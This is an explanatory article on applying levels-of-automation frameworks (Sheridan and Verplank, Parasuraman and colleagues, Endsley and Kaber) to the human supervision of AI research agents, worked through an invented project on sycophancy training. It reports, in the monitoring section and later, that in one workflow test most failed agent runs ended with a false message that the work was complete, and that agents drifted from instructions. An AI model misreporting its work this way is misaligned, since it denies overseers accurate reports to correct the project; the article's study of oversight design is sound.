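# Levels of automation applied to AI research agents

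## AI research agents, supervisory control and the five stages of a project

An AI research agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out one or more stages of a research project and chooses its own next steps within them. Given a question and a computer to work on, it can propose hypotheses, write and run code to test them, interpret the results and draft a paper. Engineers who put autopilots into aircraft and computers into power stations faced a similar question about how much work to hand over. They graded machines by level of automation, meaning how much of a decision or action the machine takes over. The best-known scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels. Research agents are hard to place on it because they produce claims about the world, and someone has to be able to find out when a claim is wrong.

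### What the agents do now

Agents can already take a project from idea to manuscript in fields where experiments are computer programs. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, though the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions.

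By autumn 2026 the volume had grown a great deal. Between August and November, agents from 35 laboratories posted 936 studies, with code and data, on the preprint platform alphaXiv, according to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents formed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and analysed the results. People set the general directions, supplied the computing power and capped the spending. A Vietnamese report on the same trial, Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), cautions that it covered only computational research and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. AI systems are also used in physical experiments. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes a laboratory at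 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden where a system built on the robot scientist Eve generates hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs experiments and interprets the results.

People still made some of the decisions in each of these cases. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three: setting the research area, choosing the specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. In earlier demonstrations, people set the area and selected the outputs. For the second version of The AI Scientist, for instance, the team picked the most promising outputs to submit. Fujimura set the area in a sentence or two, left the question to the agent, gave no research advice after the start, and reported all five runs. Every run produced a finished paper, but only other AI systems judged the papers, which is weak evidence of their quality.

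People sometimes also decide how results are scored. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. AI agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

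Agents often fail to finish a project, though, and finishing one doesn't mean getting it right. A review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites a test on 97 complete scientific workflows in which the best configurations finished 20. On correctness, Soha reports that when checks on important objections in the alphaXiv trial went beyond reading to rerunning the code and going back to the data, the main conclusion flipped in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases had already drawn an important objection, so half is not the error rate of all 936 studies. The result does suggest that reading a manuscript is a poor substitute for rerunning the work. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar split in its two case studies. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what counts as publishable, backtracked badly from dead ends and drifted from their instructions.

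### Supervisory control

These projects use supervisory control, an arrangement in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. The term is decades older than language models. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace it to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets a summary back. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

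In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer also closes a control loop. It senses the state of the task, acts, checks the result and corrects itself without asking, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. An agent that runs an experiment, reads the error message, fixes the code and runs it again does much the same.

The person's part, in Sheridan and Hennessy's account, is a cycle of five steps:

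1. **Plan:** set subgoals and decide what to hand to the computer.
2. **Instruct:** turn the plan into something the computer can carry out.
3. **Monitor:** watch the work and make small adjustments.
4. **Intervene:** break into the automatic process when necessary.
5. **Learn:** use the experience to plan better next time.

The steps feed back on one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals. Interventions lead to new instructions at intermediate intervals, and lessons reach the planning step only at long intervals.

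With a research agent, the second step can have a surprisingly large effect. Fujimura went through 13 development runs before the five that counted, revising the instructions between them. In one version, the instructions confined the agent to computer science, and none of its 15 candidate questions concerned a societal problem. The next version dropped the field and added a one-sentence hint about societal problems and open data, and 14 of the 15 questions concerned a societal problem. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, a person who writes two sentences of instructions and then leaves keeps some influence over the project.

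Monitoring is harder because, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, a supervisor of a complex, semiautonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and might be unable to weigh it all even with full access. They therefore say the machine should give the supervisor only the information needed for a decision, in the clearest form, alert the supervisor when something requires attention, and suggest possible courses of action or lay out their likely results. The supervisor then depends on what the machine reports about its own work.

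Depending on research agents to report trouble is a weakness. The workflow test that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites also recorded how runs ended in one software harness, Claude Code, with ten different models. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (about three in four) ended with a message that the work was complete.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that Sheridan's framework grew up around physical systems with clear ground truth. Research also differs from the cockpit in this respect, because only parts of a project have such ground truth. A pilot can check the altimeter to see whether the autopilot is holding its altitude. A researcher can similarly check whether a program reproduces a number, but no instrument shows whether a hypothesis was worth testing.

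Older automation mostly carried out a method that somebody had specified, but research agents also choose their methods. The closest evidence on how this changes the supervisor's work comes from programming. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked them to draw their own supervision as a diagram. Sheridan's five steps became seven activities: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the reusable instructions that guide later work. The addition of waiting and reviewing is revealing because much of the supervision had moved from watching the work to inspecting the product. Each developer coded for only about 40 minutes of a 90-minute session. They had also all seen Sheridan's scheme before drawing, which may partly explain why their diagrams resemble it and makes the differences more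 convincing.

A supervisor who inspects a product has to work out where a fault came from, which someone watching a dial mostly doesn't have to do. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists diagnosis as a separate supervisory function, between monitoring and intervening. A wrong number in a finished paper might come from a bad idea, a bad plan, a crashed run or a careless sentence, and each needs a different fix.

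### The five stages

The parts of a project need names so that people can say where a fault entered or where a person should step in, and five names are enough.

| Stage | What goes in | What someone must decide | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A research area, earlier work, a budget | Which claims are worth testing | Statements that a result could contradict |
| Design | The hypotheses | What to compare, on which data, by which measure, with how many runs | A plan that somebody else could follow |
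| Execution | The plan, code, data and computing time | How to carry out the plan, what to do when a run fails, when to stop | Raw results and a log of the work |
| Analysis | The raw results and the log | Which results count, and what they mean for each hypothesis | Findings, with their uncertainty |
| Write-up | The findings and the records behind them | What to report, what to leave out, how strongly to put it | A report or paper |

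Other publications divide the work differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites six categories from a small study of AI researchers and engineers: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communication, and studying other work. The first five match the table, and the sixth mostly contributes to creating hypotheses. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) also has six stages, but it includes one for literature review and two for writing, and none for analysis. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has four, with planning and execution combined in one.

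These are reasonable ways to describe what a system can do, but for supervision they obscure two points where a person can make a difference. One reason to keep design separate from execution is that a plan is easy to correct before the agent has spent any computing time on it. Analysis needs its own line because sound data can still support a bad conclusion.

Real projects do not always follow the order in the table. An agent may look at its first results, drop a hypothesis and design something new, all within an hour. A stage is therefore better understood as a kind of decision than as a period of time.

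### A running example

An invented project will serve as the running example. A laboratory has a language model that too often agrees with users' false claims. The laboratory asks a research agent whether training the model on 2,000 extra examples, in which a model admits an error, reduces this behavior. In 48 hours the agent proposes 40 hypotheses, runs 300 experiments and drafts a 12-page report. One researcher has 10 hours to review the work.

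Practice at admitting error might make the model more careful about what is true, or it might teach the model to back down whenever somebody objects, even when it was right. At the hypothesis stage, the agent has to think of both possibilities. At the design stage, it has to choose a comparison, perhaps a copy of the model trained on 2,000 ordinary examples, so that extra training alone cannot explain a difference. At the execution stage, it trains the copies, presents them with false claims and deals with runs that crash. At the analysis stage, it decides what counts as agreeing, for example whether "you may have a point" does. In the write-up, it decides which of the 300 experiments to include in 12 pages.

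If the design tests only false claims that open a conversation, and never a user who disputes a correct answer, the report would miss the harm that the training may have done, even if the experiments and statistics were faultless. The later stages would not necessarily reveal the gap.

If the researcher divided all 10 hours among the 300 experiments, each would get two minutes, leaving no time for the hypotheses, the plan or the report. These figures are made up, but people in the field expect a similar shortage of time for human review. Anthropic writes that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its Claude models generate it. Toner and colleagues expect heavily automated AI research to leave fewer outputs that people can follow and less time to go through them.

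Decisions at each stage should be divided between the agent and the researcher so that the researcher can still correct the project. Requiring the researcher's approval for everything leaves two minutes per experiment, so it is less safe than it sounds. Leaving everything to the agent until the report arrives gives the researcher 12 readable pages and no view of what the agent left out. Any better division has to use the researcher's 10 hours where they can do some good. The test is whether the researcher has meaningful control, which means that their intervention depends on whether the work is sound and can still change the outcome.

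## The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

The ten-level scale comes from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control teleoperators, which are vehicles with cameras, sensors and mechanical arms that an operator works from a distance. Divers were reaching the limit of safe diving depths, and the machines that might replace them were clumsy. Operators had to cope with murky water, delayed signals and an arm much slower than a human hand. Many jobs differed each time, so engineers could not program a fixed routine for them.

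A fully autonomous robot might have solved this, but nobody yet knew how to build one. The practical course was to add modest computer help and leave planning and decisions to the person. Sheridan and Verplank predicted that smarter computers would replace some human functions and put greater demands on others, so they did not expect the person's job to shrink. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes their prediction.

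A manipulator then under development at MIT shows how a computer could help with part of a task. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The computer then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the resistance was above a limit the operator had set, the nut was still on the bolt and the computer turned it again. The operator therefore chose to remove the nut but left the computer to determine when it was off.

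Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were proposed because many people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not. The book also reprints a list that Fitts published in 1951, which credits people with judgment and inductive reasoning, and machines with deduction and fast responses. Such a list can help assign a whole task to a person or a machine, but it helps less with a job they share, such as the nut.

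### The scale

The table puts the ten levels in plain words. It follows the short list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) because most later writers use that version. The last column applies each level to one decision in the running example, which experiment to run next, and assumes that the agent has thought of 60 candidates.

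| Level | Who does what | Which experiment to run next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | The researcher thinks of an experiment and runs it |
| 2 | The machine lists all the options | The agent shows all 60 candidates, and the researcher picks one |
| 3 | The machine narrows the options to a few | The agent shows four, and the researcher picks one |
| 4 | The machine suggests one option | The agent recommends one, and the researcher may run it or do something else |
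| 5 (approval) | The machine carries out its suggestion if the person says yes | The agent prepares an experiment and waits for a yes |
| 6 (veto) | The machine acts unless the person says no within a set time | The agent announces an experiment and starts it after 30 minutes unless the researcher objects |
| 7 | The machine acts, then always tells the person | The agent runs the experiment and sends the researcher a message |
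| 8 | The machine acts and tells the person only if asked | The agent runs the experiment, and the researcher has to ask about it |
| 9 | The machine acts and decides whether to tell the person | The agent runs the experiment and mentions it if it judges that the researcher should know |
| 10 | The machine decides everything and ignores the person | The agent runs what it likes, and nothing the researcher writes makes a difference |

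### The 1978 table and the 2000 list

The original table was much more detailed and filled three pages. Johnson and colleagues describe it as having a description of each level, a column for what the person does, a column for what the computer does, and arrows between the columns to show which step enables which. The steps came from a set of six functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what happened.

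The 1978 layout plainly shows each level as an arrangement between the human and the computer. The 2000 list keeps only the descriptions, and the computer is the subject of every line, so a reader can easily think that a level is a property of the machine.

The layout also lets only the person request options and only the computer tell the other what it did. Johnson and colleagues point out that this assumes the person starts each activity and has an implied duty to watch it. That assumption suits an operator with a mechanical arm, but a research agent that works for 48 hours decides for itself when to run another experiment, without waiting for a request each time.

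Some of the wording changes between the 1978 and 2000 lists affect the meaning. At level 1 in the 2000 list, the computer gives no help. In versions of the older scale on two engineering wikis, Designing Buildings and PetroWiki, the person does everything except the physical operation, which the machine performs. At level 6, the computer in the 1978 list informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the 2000 list it allows "a restricted time to veto". The newer wording limits the delay without requiring that it be long enough for the person to act.

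The titles also differ. The 1978 table was about decision-making "for a single elemental decisive step", while the 2000 table's title, according to MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, is "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", which doesn't mention a single step. The 1978 table also had a footnote indicating that other variations were possible, which the short list omits. Parasuraman and colleagues made up for some of the lost detail by applying levels separately to four functions, from acquiring information to implementing a decision.

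### Levels 2 to 4: who makes the shortlist

At levels 2, 3 and 4 the researcher makes the final choice, but doesn't have full control if the agent filters the options. If the agent shows four experiments out of 60, it has already rejected 56, and the researcher may not know which ones or why. Johnson and colleagues doubt that getting options is a lower level of autonomy than selecting one, if the machine can filter the options it gets and the person has no other way to find out what they are.

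In the running example, the agent might leave out the test in which a user disputes a correct answer, possibly for a decent reason, since the laboratory asked about false claims. The researcher then compares four experiments that all open with a false claim and picks the best. The researcher chooses carefully and freely, but the project still lacks a test of how the model responds when a user disputes a correct answer.

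Level 2 prevents this only if the machine can offer the complete set of options. A complete set may exist for a mechanical arm with a handful of possible movements, but nobody can list every experiment that bears on a research question. The 60 candidates are only the ones the agent thought of, so level 2 in research amounts to level 3 with a longer list.

A longer list of experiments doesn't necessarily give the researcher more control. Someone choosing among 60 may skim them and take the first sensible one. A single recommendation, with the reason for it and the closest alternatives, might be easier to reject. The researcher can also add an experiment the agent never proposed, but seeing what the agent considered and dropped helps a great deal.

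### Levels 5 and 6: approval and veto

The approval and veto levels differ mainly when the researcher doesn't answer. Under approval the experiment waits, while under veto it starts once the time to object runs out. If the researcher does answer, a yes lets the experiment run and a no prevents it at either level.

Suppose the agent is working on a 48-hour project and proposes an experiment at 2 a.m., when the researcher is away until 9 a.m. If the experiment needs the researcher's approval, the agent waits, and the project may lose seven hours. If the researcher instead has 30 minutes to veto it, the experiment starts by 2:30 a.m., even if it is a bad idea.

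Which mistake is worse depends on the experiment. A pointless training run on a copy of the model wastes some computing time. An experiment that overwrites the only copy of the raw results, or tries the retrained model on real users, can do damage that a later objection can't undo, and avoiding that is worth losing seven hours.

The length of the veto period matters about as much as the choice between the two levels. A period of zero seconds gives the researcher no more power than level 7, while an unlimited period amounts to requiring approval, provided that the researcher can release the experiment early. Level 6 covers everything in between, so two laboratories could both describe their agents as "level 6" even if one allows five minutes for an objection and the other allows two days.

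A veto system also leaves a poor record of what the researcher decided. If an experiment ran without objection, the researcher may have read the plan and agreed with it, or may never have seen it. An approval system at least records that someone said yes, even if they did so carelessly.

Johnson and colleagues notice that the 1978 functions include approving an action but not stopping one, even though the description of level 6 mentions stopping. They suggest that the omission came from treating the work as a neat sequence, when in fact the person has to watch while the computer proceeds. The MIT manipulator did have a stop button, which halted all movement until the operator decided what to do next. A research agent needs one too, because the veto period ends when the experiment starts, and the first sign that an experiment is bad often comes from its early results.

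### Levels 7 to 9: what the researcher hears afterwards

From level 7 upward, the agent runs the experiment without letting the researcher approve or veto it first. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the researcher learns afterwards. That information comes too late to matter much for a single decision, but it can matter a lot in a project, because a researcher who hears about experiment 12 can still redirect experiment 13.

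At level 8 the agent reports only when asked, so the researcher has to know that there is something to ask about. Keeping a complete log that nobody has to read is also level 8. At level 9 the agent decides what to tell the researcher, which is roughly what happens when it reduces 300 experiments to a 12-page report. An agent might therefore send a message after every experiment and still write its final report at level 9.

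These levels don't depend on whether the agent's message is true. An agent that reported its failed runs as complete, as agents often did in the workflow test, would still be at level 7 if it sent a message every time. The researcher would be better off with a level 8 agent that kept an accurate log.

### Several questions on one line

The scale describes different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 are about choosing, levels 5 and 6 about acting, and levels 7 to 9 about informing the human. Johnson and colleagues call this a mixture of apples and oranges. Finding options, selecting one and starting it are parts of the task, while requesting, approving and telling are ways for two parties to work together.

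The scale uses one level to describe both how an agent acts and how it informs the researcher, but these can vary separately. An agent might wait for approval before every experiment but report the results only when the researcher asks. It would be at level 5 for acting and level 8 for informing, and neither level describes the whole arrangement.

The scale leaves out many possible combinations. The machine might offer no options, all of them, a few or one. It might start after approval, after a veto period or without waiting for either. It might report always, on request or at its own discretion. By this rough count, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, and although some make little sense, the scale has only ten levels. Johnson and colleagues encountered this limit when they tried to show all the functions in one diagram and had to add the reporting rule from level 8 to level 6.

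The numbers also show only the order of the levels, not the distances between them, so arithmetic on them is unreliable. Moving from level 2 to level 3 shortens a list, while moving from level 5 to level 6, also a single step, lets experiments start while the researcher is asleep. Averages are even more misleading. If the agent chooses the hypotheses at level 9 and the researcher writes the report at level 1, the average is 5, the level of approval, although the researcher has approved nothing.

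*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a scheme for assessing the risks of AI agents in companies. It traces graded automation back to the 1978 scale, but scores autonomy alongside eleven other dimensions, including how many systems the agent can reach and how far its actions are reversible. A single score in the highest band puts the agent in the top risk tier, even if its average score is low.

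Johnson and colleagues go further and deny that the levels form a true order. Their example is a machine at level 6, which the scale ranks as semiautonomous. The machine is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can perform the whole task without help, but it has no autonomy in the sense of self-direction, because it works entirely at the person's direction.

Their objection is partly right. Levels 5, 6 and 7 don't reliably rank how much the agent shapes the research, but they do rank how easily it can start something the researcher would have refused. An agent at level 3 that keeps the best experiments off the list may shape a project more than an agent at level 7 that promptly reports everything to a researcher who acts on it.

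### One decision, and thousands of them

A level also describes only "a single elemental decisive step", and choosing the next experiment involves many steps. After the researcher approves an experiment, the agent still has to choose the wording of the false claims, the training settings, the rule for scoring an answer such as "you may have a point", and what to do if a run crashes. If each of the 300 experiments involves 20 such choices, the agent makes 6,000 choices while the researcher gives 300 approvals. "Level 5" is then accurate for launching experiments but wrong for most of the agent's decisions.

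Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Their example is the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars in which some entrants could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a car is fully autonomous on an empty road but only semiautonomous on the whole course. Similarly, a laboratory could truthfully call its agent fully autonomous at restarting crashed runs, but an outsider would learn very little about the research from that.

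The scale also rates decisions one at a time, although decisions in a project depend on one another. If the agent chooses the scoring rule at level 9, every experiment the researcher later approves uses that rule, so the researcher's approvals come after the most important decision has been made.

Omissions are even harder to place on the scale, because the researcher can approve, veto or ask about only the experiments that the agent has proposed or run. If the agent never thinks of the test with a user who disputes a correct answer, that test could be left out at any level from 2 to 10 unless the researcher thinks of it independently.

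### How Sheridan meant people to use it

Sheridan himself has said that people expected too much of the scale. Johnson and colleagues quote him as being surprised that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says, in response to the complaint that the scale gives designers no guidance, that the original paper was never meant to give any. It adds that a set of levels can take many forms.

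Sheridan's sharpest comments concern cars. The US road-safety regulator adopted a scale from 0 to 5 for automated driving, and in *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) blame it for encouraging designs that automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver. They quote Sheridan's statement that levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", and his view that the driving categories are a key example of levels that do not suit their context. In his 2018 commentary, partly reprinted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he doubts that dividing work between people and machines can become a science, and expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Other researchers criticize levels more broadly, including Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt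 that existing models describe how operators behave in complex systems.

On Sheridan's modest reading, the scale is still useful as a list of options for one specific decision. A laboratory could write down that its agent may start any run costing under $50 but must then report it (level 7), and that the agent needs approval before it changes the scoring rule (level 5). If the laboratory also wanted the agent to list the experiments it considered and rejected, it would have to add that requirement separately, because none of the ten levels includes it.

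## The four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Their method lets designers automate each function to a different level, so a system has an automation profile, or set of levels, instead of a single number. A laboratory already gives its agent two levels if it requires approval for a new scoring rule but not for a cheap run.

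### What the functions cover

The functions follow a simplified picture of how a person handles a task. The person takes in information, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. Air traffic control is one of the main examples in the 2000 paper.

| Function | Little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The screen shows every aircraft, and the controller searches it | Software shows only the aircraft it considers relevant |
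| Analysing it | The controller estimates where the two aircraft are heading | Software predicts both paths and warns that they will come too close |
| Selecting a decision | The controller thinks of a way to separate them | Software decides which aircraft should climb |
| Implementing it | The controller gives the instruction by radio | Software sends the instruction to the cockpit |

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels suit the selecting function best. For acquiring information, Parasuraman and colleagues instead distinguish highlighting from filtering. In air traffic control, highlighting some aircraft leaves the others on the screen, while filtering removes aircraft from view. A controller is unlikely to notice if one has been removed by mistake.

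Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens give THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, as one example of a profile. It has fairly high levels of automation for acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but a person controls the final action.

Laboratory machines can differ in which functions they automate. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that handles liquids according to a script with a Bayesian optimiser, a program that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. A person can select the experiments that the robot implements, or implement the experiments that the optimiser selects. Xu and colleagues assess the whole arrangement, including the people, because a platform's label may not show who is responsible for the goals or for confirming the results.

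*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for replacing several overlapping schemes with a single framework that has levels from 0 to 5, defined by how much people intervene. A single level is suitable for describing the progress of a whole field, but it leaves out too much for someone supervising an agent. An agent that only analyses data and one that only searches the literature are both at level 1, although they make different mistakes and need different checks. Even Liu and colleagues, who cite the four-function model in their risk framework, ask the user to pick one autonomy level for each agent.

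Xu and colleagues find the same weakness in performance scores. The score drops whether a robot carried out an experiment badly or the experiment was a poor choice, so no one can tell from the score which problem to fix.

### How to choose the levels

The 2000 paper also gives designers a procedure for choosing a profile:

1. Choose a function to automate.
2. Choose a level, or a range of levels, for that function.
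3. Work out how that level would affect the person, and go back to step 2 if the effects are bad.
4. Check how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost, and adjust the level again.

Step 3 covers four effects. The first is mental workload, which automation usually reduces but can increase if the machine is awkward to set up. The second is situation awareness, meaning that the person knows what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The other two are complacency, where people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, and the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

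For the two converging aircraft, a designer might consider automating the selecting function at level 4, where the software suggests that one aircraft climb, or at level 7, where it chooses the climb, acts and then tells the controller. Both could reduce the controller's workload. But at level 7 the controller no longer works through each conflict, so they may have a poorer picture of the traffic, check the software less and get out of practice. This would make it harder for them to notice a software failure and take over. In step 4, the designer would also consider that an error could cause a collision, which favors level 4.

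The same reasoning allows more automation for predicting the aircraft's paths. If a prediction is wrong, the controller can still look at the aircraft and disagree, unless the software has filtered them out.

Parasuraman and colleagues make a similar recommendation for air traffic control in general. They favor high automation for acquiring and analysing information, if the software is reliable, and for low-risk decisions. For high-risk decisions they recommend a low level, at which the machine may suggest an action but the person chooses. They define risk as the severity of an error multiplied by its probability.

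Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allow a high level of automation for high-risk decisions in exceptional cases. For example, when certain serious faults occur in a nuclear reactor, the control rods drop automatically because an operator could not respond in time. A high level can also be acceptable if nobody will ever have to take over from the machine. If designers do expect a person to take over, they must show that the person will still be able to.

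Neither exception applies much to research agents. A research decision rarely has to happen within seconds, and waiting for the researcher usually just leaves computers idle. A laboratory that wants to be able to correct its agent also can't claim that nobody will ever have to take over.

Step 3 is the most disputed part because it relies on predictions about people. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, shares Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about whether models like this one describe real operators, and all three want research to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. Wickens (2017) defends the model he co-wrote in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. The model's central trade-off is that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. Wickens argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of this trade-off can meet some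 of Kaber's concerns about using the model in design. The four functions are still useful as a list of things to decide, but a designer shouldn't treat the predicted effects as settled for a new kind of work such as research.

### Pairing each stage with one function

The quickest way to apply the model to research is to match research stages to its functions by name. Analysis becomes information analysis, execution becomes action implementation, and hypothesis and design become decision selection. A laboratory could then copy the recommendation for air traffic control, automating analysis heavily and leaving the choice of hypotheses and designs to people.

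This would be a mistake, because the analysis stage includes decisions. In the running example, someone has to decide whether "you may have a point" counts as agreeing with a false claim, and that choice could determine whether the training appears to work. A laboratory that classified the whole stage as information analysis would hand over the choice without noticing.

Execution doesn't match implementing either, because an experiment both carries out a plan and acquires information by producing measurements. Xu and colleagues distinguish intervention, which deliberately changes the thing under study, from acquisition, which determines where, when or how to measure it. They add that a measurement can itself disturb the specimen.

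The hypothesis stage has a different problem because someone has to think of hypotheses, as with experiments, before anyone can select one. The 2000 model has no separate function for generating options and includes it in the selection function.

The research write-up has no counterpart in air traffic control. The controller's task is over once the aircraft have separated, and a written account of it is mostly paperwork. In research, other people rely on the account. An agent that writes the text is performing action implementation, but it is also performing decision selection when it leaves out an experiment.

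### Four functions in every stage

A better mapping places all four functions inside each stage, because every stage involves gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do and doing it. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemist's work in similar terms, as retrieving earlier evidence, interpreting noisy outputs, rejecting bad candidates, deciding what to do next and using scientific tools to do it.

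Setting a level for each stage without separating the functions can cause confusion. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, has a separate L1 to L5 scale for experimentation and monitoring. At L2 the AI launches experiments from fixed templates, at L3 it designs routine experiments, and at L5 it also identifies the research questions. The higher levels therefore extend the AI's role to more stages of the project as well as giving it more freedom within one stage. An agent that chose the research questions but left people to run the experiments would have no clear place on the scale.

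The grid below shows one possible profile for the running example, rating each stage separately on Sheridan and Verplank's levels. For acquiring and analysing information, levels 7 and 8 both mean that the agent does the work without asking, but they differ in what it tells the researcher afterwards.

| Stage | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
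| Hypothesis | **7.** The agent searches earlier work and sends its list of sources, which is short enough to skim | **7.** It explains what the earlier results suggest, so that the researcher can disagree | **3.** It narrows 40 hypotheses to eight and the researcher picks, because all later work depends on the choice | **5.** It turns the picks into exact predictions and waits for a yes, because the wording fixes what would count against them |
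| Design | **7.** It lists the data and test questions it found, because a gap here limits the plan | **7.** It calculates how many runs the comparison needs and shows the calculation, which anyone can repeat | **4.** It recommends one plan and the researcher may change it, because adding a test is still cheap | **5.** It writes the scoring code and waits for a yes, because the code affects every run |
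| Execution | **8.** It keeps a full log for the researcher to consult, because nobody has time to read it all | **7.** It reports why a run crashed, because crashes in only one copy of the model could distort the comparison | **7.** It decides whether to repeat a crashed run and reports the decision, because a repeat with the same settings is cheap | **8.** It starts runs under the approved plan without a message, because 300 messages would bury the important ones |
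| Analysis | **7.** It reports how many runs started, finished and went missing, because missing runs can bias a result | **7.** It scores the answers and sends the scores, so that the researcher can rescore a sample | **4.** It recommends a verdict on each hypothesis and the researcher decides, because the same numbers may have several explanations | **5.** It waits for a yes before it excludes a run, because exclusions can create an effect |
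| Write-up | **7.** It lists all findings and marks those missing from the draft, so that the researcher can see the omissions | **7.** It links each number to the run behind it, so that the researcher can check a few | **4.** It proposes what to report and how strongly to put it, and the researcher decides, because readers will rely on that choice | **5.** It prepares the report but sends it to nobody without a yes, because a published error is hard to take back |

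The levels come from the costs of errors in this one project, and another laboratory could reasonably choose different levels. Suppose each run costs $20 and one launch in ten is pointless. Checking a launch beforehand then prevents an expected loss of at most $2. A bad scoring rule could spoil all 300 runs, which cost $6,000. If the chance of a bad rule is 5%, checking the rule could prevent an expected loss of $300, 150 times as much. These figures are invented, but the difference would remain large with most plausible figures.

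Eight of the 20 cells are at level 5 or lower, so the researcher has to act in them. If the researcher divided their 10 hours equally among these cells, each would get 75 minutes, instead of two minutes for each experiment. But some cells contain several decisions. If the researcher picks all eight hypotheses, 75 minutes allows about nine minutes for each verdict in the analysis stage.

The grid roughly matches the profile that Parasuraman and colleagues recommend for air traffic control, with high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information and low levels for important decisions. The comparison is weakest on the reliability of information, which their recommendation depends on. Engineers can measure how often radar misses an aircraft, but research agents often reported failed runs as complete in the workflow test described earlier.

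The researcher's decisions in the selecting column are only as good as the information in the two columns before it. If the agent reports that all 300 runs finished when 40 did not, the researcher may reach the wrong verdict even after careful thought. The count should therefore come from the computing system's own records, which provide an independent check on the agent's report.

Even an honest agent can be wrong about what happened in a run. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions a researcher commanded, those the experiment realized and those the instruments observed. They have physical experiments in mind, but the distinction applies to software too. A researcher may specify 2,000 training examples while a damaged file supplies only 1,400. The agent could then report a result for 2,000 examples without having checked. Somebody who read a log of what the program loaded would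 see the difference.

### A separate function for generating options

The grid still doesn't show who thought of the 40 hypotheses. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), published a year before the four-function model, presents a taxonomy that does. Its four functions are monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each of its ten levels assigns these functions to the person, the computer or both.

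Four of those levels show why generating matters. The person and the computer share the monitoring in all of them.

| Level in the taxonomy | Who generates options | Who selects | Who implements | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | The researcher thinks of the hypotheses and picks some, and the agent tests them |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | The agent and the researcher both propose hypotheses, and the researcher picks |
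| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | The researcher may pick only from the agent's hypotheses |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | The agent proposes, picks and tests, and the researcher watches and can intervene |

In batch processing, decision support and the rigid system, the person selects and the computer implements, so a profile with only those two functions could make the three look identical. But they differ considerably in how likely the researcher is to test the missing case, a user who disputes a correct answer. In the rigid system, the researcher can test that case only if the agent proposes it, while in decision support the researcher can add it.

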